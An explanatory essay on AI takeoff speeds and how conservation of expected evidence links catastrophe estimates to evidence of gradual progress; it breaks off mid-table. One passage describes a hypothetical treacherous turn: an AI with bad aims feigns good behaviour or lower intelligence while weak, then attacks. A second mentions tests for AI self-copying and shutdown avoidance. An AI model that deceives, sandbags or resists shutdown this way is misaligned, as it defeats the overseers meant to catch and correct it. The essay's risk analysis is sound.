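# Conservation of expected evidence and slower-than-expected AI takeoff

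## What is AI takeoff, and why was its speed thought to matter for catastrophe?

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond that level. People have argued about its speed since 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought AI would reach superhuman levels in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later rounds of the same dispute.

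Many people in this debate fear that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. A person's catastrophe estimate, written P(D), is the probability they assign to that outcome. These estimates are often conditional. For example, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and is the best-known advocate of the gradual view, sees a 50% chance of disaster if AI companies move as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

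Takeoff speed can serve as the condition too. Let F stand for a fast takeoff, which lasts days to months or contains a sudden jump in capability, and so leaves people little time to react. Let S stand for a slow takeoff, which takes years and produces powerful but not yet overwhelming AI along the way. P(D|F) and P(D|S) are then the estimates a person would hold if they knew takeoff was fast or slow, respectively. If the two estimates differ, that person is treating takeoff speed as evidence about catastrophe. Conservation of expected evidence, a theorem of probability, then implies that someone whose estimate would rise on seeing F must expect it to fall on seeing S. Whether this applies to a particular person's estimates depends on what they meant by "slow" and why they thought speed mattered.

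### Three meanings of "slower than expected"

Someone who says AI is going slower than expected may mean that it is arriving later. Forecasts of arrival dates are called timelines, and they change often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If he had moved the date later instead, he would have changed his forecast of when takeoff starts, but not necessarily of how long it lasts. Researchers also disagree about dates. Kokotajlo gives better than even odds that runaway progress will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%, as Patel reported in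 *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

The remark may instead mean that no jump has come. In a definition included in Matthew Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the researcher Katja Grace describes a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict. She measures its size by the years of ordinary progress it skips. If chess programs gained 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 500 at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Guns never had a significant discontinuity. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and many small inventions improved them over several centuries. The atomic bomb is the usual example of a discontinuity, because a chain reaction does not run at all until every piece is in place.

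The remark may instead be about duration, the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Usage has changed since then, and a three-year takeoff is slow under the definition of S above but moderate on Bostrom's scale.

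An invented case shows how far these meanings can come apart. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster predicts human-level AI in 2040, after one startling breakthrough, and then two more years before AI scores 800 on an index where human experts score 100. Events go like this:

| Date | AI's score | Months since the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 25 | – |
| September 2027 | 50 | 8 |
| March 2028 | 100 | 6 |
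| July 2028 | 200 | 4 |
| October 2028 | 400 | 3 |
| December 2028 | 800 | 2 |

The table shows no jumps. Each doubling takes between two-thirds and three-quarters as long as the one before, so a curve fitted to the early rows could have roughly predicted the later ones. Yet AI reached human level twelve years earlier than forecast, and went from 100 to 800 in nine months when the forecaster had expected two years. The forecaster can truthfully call this more gradual than expected, but that is not a good reason to worry less, because those nine months are a fast takeoff by the definitions above.

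Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* of having long misread "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar time, and proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because AI would contribute to AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody would seriously apply AI to that research until near the end. This expectation could be wrong if early AI helps research very little. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early, gradual takeoff is the safest available route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

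### Recursive self-improvement

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement. An AI that is better than its designers at designing AI can build a better successor, which can build a better one still. "Foom" is slang for a sudden runaway of this kind. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in design can make a huge change in output. If each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a similar threshold in economic terms. Progress speeds up if each doubling of total research effort yields more than one doubling in the quality of AI software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the time between generations also matters. If every generation of AI needs six months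 to produce the next, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time. For that, the generation time must shrink rapidly towards zero.

It remains an open question whether the loop would start abruptly. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it should not, since people will work out how to build a slightly worse version of something first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will therefore come before one that is great at it, and will already speed up progress a little. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days. Something like the mediocre stage has since arrived. According to invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the evaluation group METR found that the rate of AI research progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly through Anthropic's own use of AI. Mowshowitz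 (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, doubts that the process has a single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has begun in earnest and people are dropping out of the loop.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano also proposed a way to distinguish the two kinds of takeoff without measuring intelligence. He used world economic output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If a one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

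The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If output grows 3% a year for three years and 100% in the fourth, it more than doubles over the four years, but only because of the last one. No four-year doubling was complete before that year began, so the takeoff is fast. If growth instead runs at 15%, 20%, 25% and then 30%, output grows by a factor of 2.24 without doubling in any single year. The takeoff then counts as slow, even if growth hits 100% the year after.

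So a "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be extremely fast by any historical standard. Christiano doubted that overwhelmingly powerful AI would arrive in a world that still looked ordinary, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. Hanson is usually classed as "slow", but *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that he thought machine intelligence might make the economy double in a matter of months. The same catalogue also allows for "no takeoff", the view that growth never comes close to these rates.

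Yudkowsky objects to the yardstick itself. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after AI has learned to drive, and a catastrophe needs nobody's permit. Output could therefore stay close to its old trend until the end, even if the underlying technology had improved smoothly all the while. It is a fair objection to output as a warning sign. As a definition the test does better, since people who disagree about everything else can check it against the same statistics. (Whether the world economy is on course to pass it is a separate question.)

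### What the jump did in Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued in detail that superhuman AI would probably lead to existential catastrophe because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI aims that match what its makers want. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) found that the argument also assumed that superintelligence would come through a jump in the capabilities of one system. On his analysis, Bostrom needed this assumption in three places.

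He first needed a fast takeoff to support the claim that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Such an AI has to outclass the next-best AI as well as the humans. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and the rival may be able to resist. But if capability grows a thousandfold in a week, a rival one week behind is helpless. People who expected a slow takeoff therefore expected many AIs of comparable strength, and an outcome that depended on the usual messy competition among governments and companies.

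Sudden progress also rules out trial and error. Engineers mostly make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what broke. If AI jumps to superhuman ability, researchers have no nearly superhuman systems to practise on, so their alignment methods must be ready beforehand and work the first time without having been tested. A slow takeoff gives them years to practise on systems somewhat below the dangerous level, and time to persuade governments. How much this helps depends on whether the faults can be fixed. Developers might see that an early system has the wrong aims, fail to correct it, and keep selling it because it is useful enough.

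Finally, a sudden jump in capability supported the idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI with bad aims behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise switch it off, and attacks once it expects to win. If capability arrives all at once, the first AI to think of deceiving people may also be the first that can get away with it. Gradual progress should produce clumsier systems earlier, and people should catch some of them trying. A gradualist might admit to being wary of relying on this, because the clumsier systems may not try. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which estimates that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year while pretending to be less intelligent than it is, so people would see no warning before the attack.

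Anyone who took their catastrophe estimate from Bostrom's argument thus had reason to put P(D|F) above P(D|S), and giving up the premise of a fast takeoff would change their estimate. By 2019, though, some prominent people had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities and were still worried. Christiano and Grace argued that even under gradual progress, misaligned AI could lead to a future no longer controlled by human values, and others pointed to misuse or to war between great powers. Adamczewski observed that these newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and that it was often unclear which of them had persuaded any given person. How much each argument depends on a fast takeoff has to be assessed separately.

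Sammy Martin argued on LessWrong that observers had made too much of this change because they confused two claims, that progress would be discontinuous and that it would be very rapid. The old argument about self-improvement shows that an AI above human level in every relevant skill could improve itself quickly. Christiano never denied this. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens between present-day AI and that point, and the change was a loss of confidence that there would be a jump in between. The table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* supports Martin's view. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff and Christiano's slow one both include an intelligence explosion, but they differ on whether the world changes much beforehand and whether one project leaps ahead. Kokotajlo's scenario doesn't fit neatly with either, since one project gains a decisive advantage without a discontinuity. Christiano's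 current forecast is also consistent with Martin's view. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

Most of Adamczewski's analysis still holds after Martin's reply, because much of the benefit of warnings and trial and error would come before AI reaches human level. Martin thought that any scheme in which weaker AIs supervise stronger ones would probably fail if there were a jump, but might work in a takeoff that was continuous but very fast. A person can accept that an explosion follows human-level AI and still have good reason to set P(D|F) well above P(D|S). But if Martin is right about what both camps believed, someone who has seen no jump so far still has little reason to expect a long transition once AI reaches human level.

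## What does conservation of expected evidence require?

The rule that ties P(D|F) and P(D|S) to a person's present estimate is a theorem that holds for any hypothesis and any observation. Yudkowsky (2007) named and derived it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A person's belief before an observation must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after it, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each one.

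The derivation takes three lines. H is the hypothesis, E is a possible observation, and ¬E means that E is not observed.

P(H) = P(H)

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E)

The first line is trivial. The second is the rule of total probability. H can be true with E or without it, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to P(H). The third line rewrites each case using the definition of conditional probability. P(H|E) is the belief in H that E would justify, and P(E) is the chance of seeing E, so the right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by the chance of each.

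Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for an illness that 100 of them have. The test comes back positive for 80 of the ill and for 180 of the 900 healthy. A positive result raises a patient's probability of being ill from 10% to about 31% (80 out of 260), and a negative result lowers it to about 3% (20 out of 740). Since 26% of patients test positive and 74% test negative, the average probability after testing is still 10%.

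A commenter under Yudkowsky's post rearranged the last line to show the changes in belief:

(P(H|E) − P(H)) × P(E) + (P(H|¬E) − P(H)) × P(¬E) = 0

In the clinic example, a 26% chance of a 20.8 percentage point rise balances a 74% chance of a 7.3 point fall. As long as both results are possible, one bracket can be positive only if the other is negative. So if seeing E would raise a belief, failing to see E has to lower it, though perhaps only by a tiny amount.

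Yudkowsky concluded that people can look for evidence to test a theory, but not to confirm it. A researcher can pick a test that a favourite theory is almost certain to pass, but then a pass will barely raise the researcher's confidence, and a failure should greatly reduce it.

### Guilty either way

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from the German witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who heard the confessions of people condemned for witchcraft, attacked the trials in *Cautio Criminalis*, published anonymously in 1631. One passage, translated in *The Methods of the Witch-Persecutions*, follows an accused woman he calls Gaia. Her judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, since one kind of wickedness suggests another, and a good life as proof too, because witches try to seem respectable. They took fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience, and calm as the bold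 front that witches put on. If she died under torture, they said the Devil had broken her neck.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that Gaia is a witch, and then asks about her past. Learning that she has led a bad life would raise his estimate to 20%, and learning that she has led a good one would raise it to 15%. Whatever the chances of the two answers, his average later estimate lies between 15% and 20%, so it can't be 10%. Either he should have been more suspicious before he asked, or he is misreading at least one of the answers. If he insists that a good life is evidence of witchcraft, he has to accept that a bad life is evidence against it.

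The mistake is hard to spot in a single trial, because each accused woman had only one past and showed only one reaction, fear or calm. Spee could see it because he had followed many cases. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment, when either result is still possible.

Spee also understood what would count as real evidence of guilt. In *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, he appeals to the imperial criminal code, under which a court should believe a confession made under torture only if it contains things that no innocent person could know or say. A statistician would express this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the torture is bad enough, innocent and guilty people both confess, so the ratio is close to 1 and the confession is almost no evidence of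 guilt. A detail that only the culprit could know has a very high ratio.

### Older versions of the theorem

Mathematicians knew the theorem long before it had this name. It is a case of the law of total expectation, under which the average of group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average. The theorem also makes a learner's successive beliefs a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one. Skyrms uses this property in *The Value of Knowledge* to show that the beliefs of someone who keeps learning forever will, with probability one, converge to a limit.

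Conservation of expected evidence is closely related to what philosophers call the reflection principle, after Bas van Fraassen's work in the 1980s. Under this principle, if a person supposes that they will give a claim a probability of 30% tomorrow, then on that supposition they should give it 30% today. Skyrms has a version for someone who is certain of their later belief: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Breaking the principle can lose a person money. Suppose someone is at 10% today and certain to be at 30% tomorrow, and a ticket pays $100 if the claim is true. They will sell the ticket for $10 today and buy it back for $30 tomorrow, losing $20 whether or not the claim is true.

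The reflection principle holds only under restrictions, which Spohn (2023) describes as well known by now. In Skyrms's example, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. This gives him no reason to think the rocks are safer today, because he doesn't regard the song as information about them. The three-line derivation still holds in his case because it concerns P(H|E), the belief that the evidence would justify, and Ulysses knows that he will end up believing something else.

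Evidence can be worth gathering even though a rational person expects, on average, to be no more confident afterwards. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person who can make a free observation before choosing expects to do at least as well as by choosing at once, and better if the result might change the choice. Suppose a buyer is 60% sure that a used car is sound. Buying a sound car would gain $1,000 and buying a bad one would lose $2,000, so buying has an expected loss of $200 and the buyer should walk away. With a free inspection that settles the matter, the buyer gains $1,000 in 60% of cases and walks away in the rest, for an expected gain of $600. The average belief is still 60% after the inspection, but the buyer can now buy the car only if it is sound. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish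 logician, and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

### People can often predict the direction

The theorem requires only that the average expected change in a belief be zero, so a rational person can often predict which way they will change their mind. People tend to shorten the theorem to "a rational person can't predict which way they will change their mind", which is the first of six errors that Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, lists in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). If a voter is 99% sure that her candidate has won and is about to open the newspaper, she should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to go up. It will probably rise by one point, to 100%, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero. In Demski's example, someone mostly believes a universal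 law, and every day without a counterexample makes them slightly more confident. A single counterexample would destroy the belief, but they don't expect to find one.

Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that questions with a deadline often work like this. Suppose a forecaster thinks a head of state has a 1% chance of dying in any given month. The chance of a death within the year is then about 11.4%. If the head of state survives the first month, it drops to about 10.5%, and it keeps falling with each month survived. The forecaster can expect this decline but has no reason to start lower, because there is a 1% chance that the head of state will die in the first month and the forecast will jump to 100%.

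A forecast can be likely to climb steadily even without a deadline. In January 2022 forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, since news usually favours the eventual winner. Lewis suggests that good news might have moved that person to 63% and bad news to 54%. The expected change is then zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. After several such updates, the most likely record is a fairly steady climb, which could look to others like a failure to see the obvious.

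Yudkowsky himself seems to have got this wrong in a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, where he mocked people who update slowly in predictable directions and wrote that a sane person's beliefs should follow "a random epistemic walk". In his 2007 post, he correctly wrote that a good chance of weak evidence one way has to balance a small chance of strong evidence the other way. Perhaps he was only being brief on Facebook. But someone who took the remark as advice, and jumped early to wherever the forecasts seemed to be heading, would do worse. Lewis imagines ten events, each of which the crowd correctly puts at 90%, and a forecaster who says 99% every time. Nine of the events happen, so nine times out of ten the crowd ends up moving towards this forecaster. The forecaster still has the worse Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error: 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because the extra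 error from the one miss outweighs the reduction from the nine hits. Steady drift can also be a sign of sluggish updating, but it takes a record over many questions to tell.

### How much more convinced can a person expect to become?

Someone may be able to predict the direction in which their estimate will move, but there is a limit on how likely they can think a large rise is. If they give a hypothesis probability p, they can give at most a 1/x chance to their estimate ever reaching x times p. For example, they should think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever double.

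To see why, let T stand for the event that the belief reaches xp at some point. When it first gets there, the person gives H a probability of at least xp. If they trust their later self to have learned something, then by the reflection principle P(H|T) is at least xp today. H can be true with or without T, so P(H) is at least as large as P(H and T). That gives

p ≥ P(H and T) = P(H|T) × P(T) ≥ xp × P(T)

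and dividing by xp leaves P(T) ≤ 1/x. (Mathematicians will recognise this as a case of Ville's inequality for martingales.)

For instance, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% can assign at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 20%. The chance can be that high only if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero, since 10% of 20% is the full 2%. If a piece of news will move their estimate to either 20% or 1%, the chance that it moves to 20% is about 5%.

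The bound also applies to doubt. A person who is 99% sure of something has 1% doubt, so they can give at most a one in ten chance to ever being only 90% sure. This makes regular swings in confidence hard to justify. Going from 10% to 20% has a probability of at most 1/2. Going back to 10% means doubt grows from 80% to 90%, which has a probability of at most 8/9. Someone at 10% can therefore give less than a 2% chance to making that round trip five times.

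The limit is much looser for moderate falls from a low starting point. A person who gives a claim a 10% chance can think it almost 95% likely that they will at some point give it 5%, because their probability that the claim is false only has to rise from 90% to 95%.

### When almost any fact would point the same way

In a later essay about forecasting AI from biology, Yudkowsky seems to contradict his own theorem. He describes learning more about a subject, changing his mind, and then realising that he could have predicted the change, because almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction.

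Sometimes it can, if the rare exceptions are strong enough, as with the universal law. But often no exception could be strong enough. Suppose someone believes H at 40% and is about to learn one of ten equally likely facts. Nine of them would each raise the belief to 50%, and together they contribute 45 percentage points to the average later belief. The tenth can't contribute less than zero, so the average is at least 45%. The person's 40% was therefore too low before they learned anything, and they should raise it without waiting to find out which fact is true.

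The remark therefore describes someone noticing that their earlier beliefs violated the theorem. For example, a homeowner expects a new kitchen to take six weeks, but would add time if they heard about a late delivery, a sick plumber or damp in the wall. They also think some such setback is likely, though they can't say which. If no equally likely good news would shorten the job, their beliefs already imply that it will take more than six weeks on average.

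Yudkowsky's own case is more open to dispute. He thought that anyone who knew in detail how brains and AI systems use computation would see enormous differences between them and stop using the brain's total computation to forecast AI. Anyone who expects the details to show this should stop now, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who thinks the details might reveal a relevant similarity. The theorem doesn't determine which expectation is right.

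### Other mistakes on Demski's list

Another error is to think that a test is worthless unless it can come out both ways. Demski sometimes looks around, asks whether he is dreaming, and confidently concludes that he is awake. He almost never concludes that he is asleep, because he doesn't manage to carry out the check in dreams. It is still a good check, since he completes it only when awake. Similarly, a smoke alarm has no signal for "no fire", but its noise is evidence of fire and its silence is some evidence of safety. The theorem's two cases are observing E and not observing E, and a person may fail to observe E without ever observing its opposite. Demski is mathematically confident of this general point but less sure of the dream example.

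A subtler mistake is to think that everyone should be less confident in their own conclusions, however good their reasons, because people who trust their own reasoning are often overconfident and cranks also believe they reason carefully. Demski replies that people have to apply conservation of expected evidence to everything they know, including the details of the reasoning, and not just to the broad category it falls into. A person who badly wants 8 + 8 to be 12 can still check by doing the sum, and the wish can't easily distort basic arithmetic. Demski is more than 80% confident that this reply holds in over 90% of realistic cases, though he admits it's unclear how to make that a real empirical claim.

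The next mistake is to ignore every argument from someone who picks a conclusion first and then looks for support. Demski says he made this mistake himself for some time. He took the idea from Yudkowsky's warning about a clever arguer who does this for money. But that rule would require a listener to ignore a valid mathematical proof if its author had only ever tried to prove one side. Demski now thinks the listener should estimate how convincing a case to expect from someone who is selecting evidence, and update on the difference between that and the case they actually make. If a skilled advocate with plenty of time comes up with three feeble points, the listener should become less confident of the conclusion, even if all three points favour it.

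If a good reason for a claim would have raised the listener's belief, the lack of one must lower it. Demski is moderately confident that someone who can't give a reason isn't necessarily wrong, because people can believe things for good reasons that they can't put into words. The size of the drop depends on how often people who are right can explain themselves, compared with people who are wrong. If both groups can do so about equally often, a failure to explain is hardly evidence at all.

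Demski is least sure about the remaining item, the idea that people can't credibly say anything while under pressure to say a particular thing. He used to go silent in such situations. He now suggests mentioning the pressure, which is some evidence of honesty because a person giving in to it would be unlikely to bring it up.

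## Why would anyone alarmed by fast takeoff have to be reassured by its absence?

Suppose someone would become more worried about catastrophe if they learned that takeoff was going to be fast. Assume for now that takeoff must be either fast (F) or slow (S). The argument that gradual progress should reassure them then runs as follows:

1. Learning F would raise the person's estimate, so P(D|F) is higher than P(D).
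2. The person isn't certain about speed, so P(F) lies somewhere between 0 and 1.
3. By conservation of expected evidence, P(D) = P(D|F) × P(F) + P(D|S) × P(S).
4. If one of the two numbers in an average is above the average, the other is below it. So P(D|S) is lower than P(D).
5. Some observation E, such as several years of gradual progress, is more probable if takeoff will be slow than if it will be fast. Seeing E therefore lowers P(F).
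6. E bears on catastrophe only through what it reveals about speed.
7. So seeing E must lower the person's estimate.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what the person would think if they knew how takeoff will go. Nobody will know that until it is over, so steps 5 to 7 extend the argument to the evidence people have in the meantime. The first four steps are hard to dispute as long as there are only two possibilities. Steps 5 and 6 are claims about the world, and either could be false.

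Anyone who tries to avoid step 4 by treating a slow takeoff as bad news too makes the same mistake as the witch-trial judges. If learning S would make them more worried, learning F would have to make them less worried.

The expected changes have to balance, so someone who thinks F and S are equally likely must expect a fall under S as large as the rise under F. Someone who gives F a 20% chance needs a fall only a quarter as large as the rise, because they mostly expected a slow takeoff.

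METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI progress was to speed up about threefold before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups gave clearly higher probabilities to extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, on the assumption that this acceleration happened. A forecaster whose probability of such an event rises on that assumption must lower it on the assumption that the acceleration doesn't happen. For an expert at 20%, the fall is a quarter of the rise, and for a superforecaster at 8% it is less than a tenth.

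Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. If the evaluators found nothing, the worried group would worry less, since AI would have improved for years without these abilities becoming apparent. To show how informative such questions were, the researchers described a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2%, and the other answer would raise it to 29.7%. The fall is four times as large as the rise because the reassuring answer is a quarter as likely as the other.

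### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.6 if takeoff is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Their current overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

Now let E stand for gradual progress over the next few years. The person gives E a probability of 0.8 if takeoff will be slow and 0.4 if it will be fast. (The second figure is well above zero because a fast takeoff could follow years of ordinary progress.) The easiest way to see what happens next is to imagine 1,000 possible futures in these proportions:

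| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 200 futures, 120 catastrophes | 400 futures, 80 catastrophes | 600 futures, 200 catastrophes |
| No gradual progress | 300 futures, 180 catastrophes | 100 futures, 20 catastrophes | 400 futures, 200 catastrophes |

If the person sees gradual progress, they are in one of the 600 futures in the top row. Of those, 200 end in catastrophe, so their estimate falls to 0.33. If they don't see it, they are in the bottom row, where half the futures end in catastrophe, so their estimate rises to 0.50. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.50, which is 0.40 again.

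Gradual progress is weaker evidence about catastrophe than about takeoff speed. It is twice as probable under slow takeoff as under fast, so its likelihood ratio for slow takeoff is 2. But it occurs in 400 of the 600 futures without a catastrophe (67%) and 200 of the 400 with one (50%), so its likelihood ratio for avoiding catastrophe is only about 1.33. *Dwindling Confirmation* (Shogenji and Roche, 2014) proves that support always weakens in this way when evidence supports one claim only by supporting another. Someone can therefore change their mind a good deal about takeoff speed and only a little about catastrophe.

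### What sets the size of the fall

If gradual progress matters only through speed, seeing it leaves P(D|F) and P(D|S) as they were and changes only the weights on them:

P(D|E) = P(D|F) × P(F|E) + P(D|S) × P(S|E)

P(D) = P(D|F) × P(F) + P(D|S) × P(S)

Whatever probability F loses, S gains. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives

P(D|E) − P(D) = (P(F|E) − P(F)) × (P(D|F) − P(D|S))

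The catastrophe estimate changes by the change in the probability of fast takeoff multiplied by the gap between the two conditional estimates. In the example, P(F) falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and the gap is 0.4, so the estimate falls by 0.067, or about seven percentage points.

The gap between the two conditional estimates measures how much takeoff speed matters to a person's overall estimate. Suppose someone else also starts at 0.40 and has the same views about speed, but has conditional estimates of 0.45 and 0.35. The same evidence lowers their overall estimate by less than two percentage points. So an onlooker who knows only that both people started at 0.40 can't tell how far either should have moved.

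The other factor, the change in P(F), depends on the strength of the evidence and on the person's initial probability of a fast takeoff. The next table varies only that initial probability, keeping the conditional estimates at 0.6 and 0.2 and the evidence at two to one.

| Initial P(F) | Initial P(D) | P(D) after gradual progress | P(D) if certain of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
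| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

People at both ends of the table hardly change their risk estimates, for different reasons. Someone who gave fast takeoff only a 5% chance already expected gradual progress, so even certainty that takeoff would be slow would lower their estimate by only two points. Someone who gave it 95% would lower theirs by 38 points if they became certain of a slow takeoff, but evidence that favors slow takeoff two to one only reduces their P(F) to about 0.90. This person can reasonably say that a few years of gradual progress made almost no difference to them.

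They can't keep saying it forever, though. Their odds on fast takeoff start at 19 to 1, and each piece of evidence of the same strength halves them. After five pieces, P(F) is about 0.37 and the catastrophe estimate is down to 0.35. This assumes that the pieces are independent. Five successive years of one trend would be weaker evidence, since whatever kept progress gradual in one year probably did so in the next. Still, initial confidence alone can't explain an estimate that hasn't moved at all after a long run of such evidence.

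In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and asked each for events that would significantly change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters rated. A question scored highly if its answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot and the forecaster also thought that answer reasonably likely. By this standard, "Will takeoff be slow?" is a poor question for people at either end of the table and a good one for those in the middle, whose estimates should visibly move.

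### When gradual progress matters in another way

Step 6 of the argument assumed that gradual progress matters to the chance of catastrophe only as evidence about takeoff speed. Philosophers call this condition screening off. If someone already knew how fast takeoff would be, learning that progress beforehand was gradual would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Without some such condition, the argument can fail completely. Roche and Shogenji's *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives an everyday example. Academic philosophers are more likely to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives a case with exact numbers. If a card drawn from a standard pack is a heart, it is certainly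 red, and learning that a card is red raises the chance that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2, but learning that it is a heart lowers that chance to 0.

Something similar could happen with AI if gradual progress were dangerous in itself. Perhaps people get used to AI that improves a little each year, and let it run things they would never have handed to a system that appeared overnight. Suppose the person in the worked example believes this. They still put P(D|F) at 0.6 and P(D|S) at 0.2 overall, but they split each of these according to whether gradual progress comes first:

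| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| P(D) after gradual progress | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| P(D) without it | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Gradual progress still lowers P(F) to one-third. The new estimate is then 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.225 = 0.40. This person would be alarmed to learn that takeoff was fast and accepts that gradual progress makes a fast takeoff less likely, but is still right not to change their estimate.

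The effect could also go the other way. If Bostrom is right, gradual progress gives engineers weaker systems to practise on. Much of that practice would come before AI reaches human level, so it would help somewhat even if a fast takeoff followed, and the estimate should fall by more than the formula gives. Roche proved that full screening off isn't necessary. His result implies that the estimate must fall as long as gradual progress doesn't make catastrophe more likely at either speed, and the formula then gives the smallest possible fall. So the exception applies only to people who think gradual progress adds to the danger at a given takeoff speed. That view is coherent, but it is awkward for anyone who has argued that a slow takeoff would be safer because it gives people practice and warning.

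### "Not fast" includes a stall

The main logical gap is in the assumption that takeoff must be either fast or slow. The theorem compares F with everything that isn't F, and this includes the possibility that AI stops improving before it gets anywhere near a takeoff. Suppose a person divides the future into three:

| Outcome | Probability | P(D) in that outcome | Contribution to P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
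| Jump | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Gradual progress | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Stall | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

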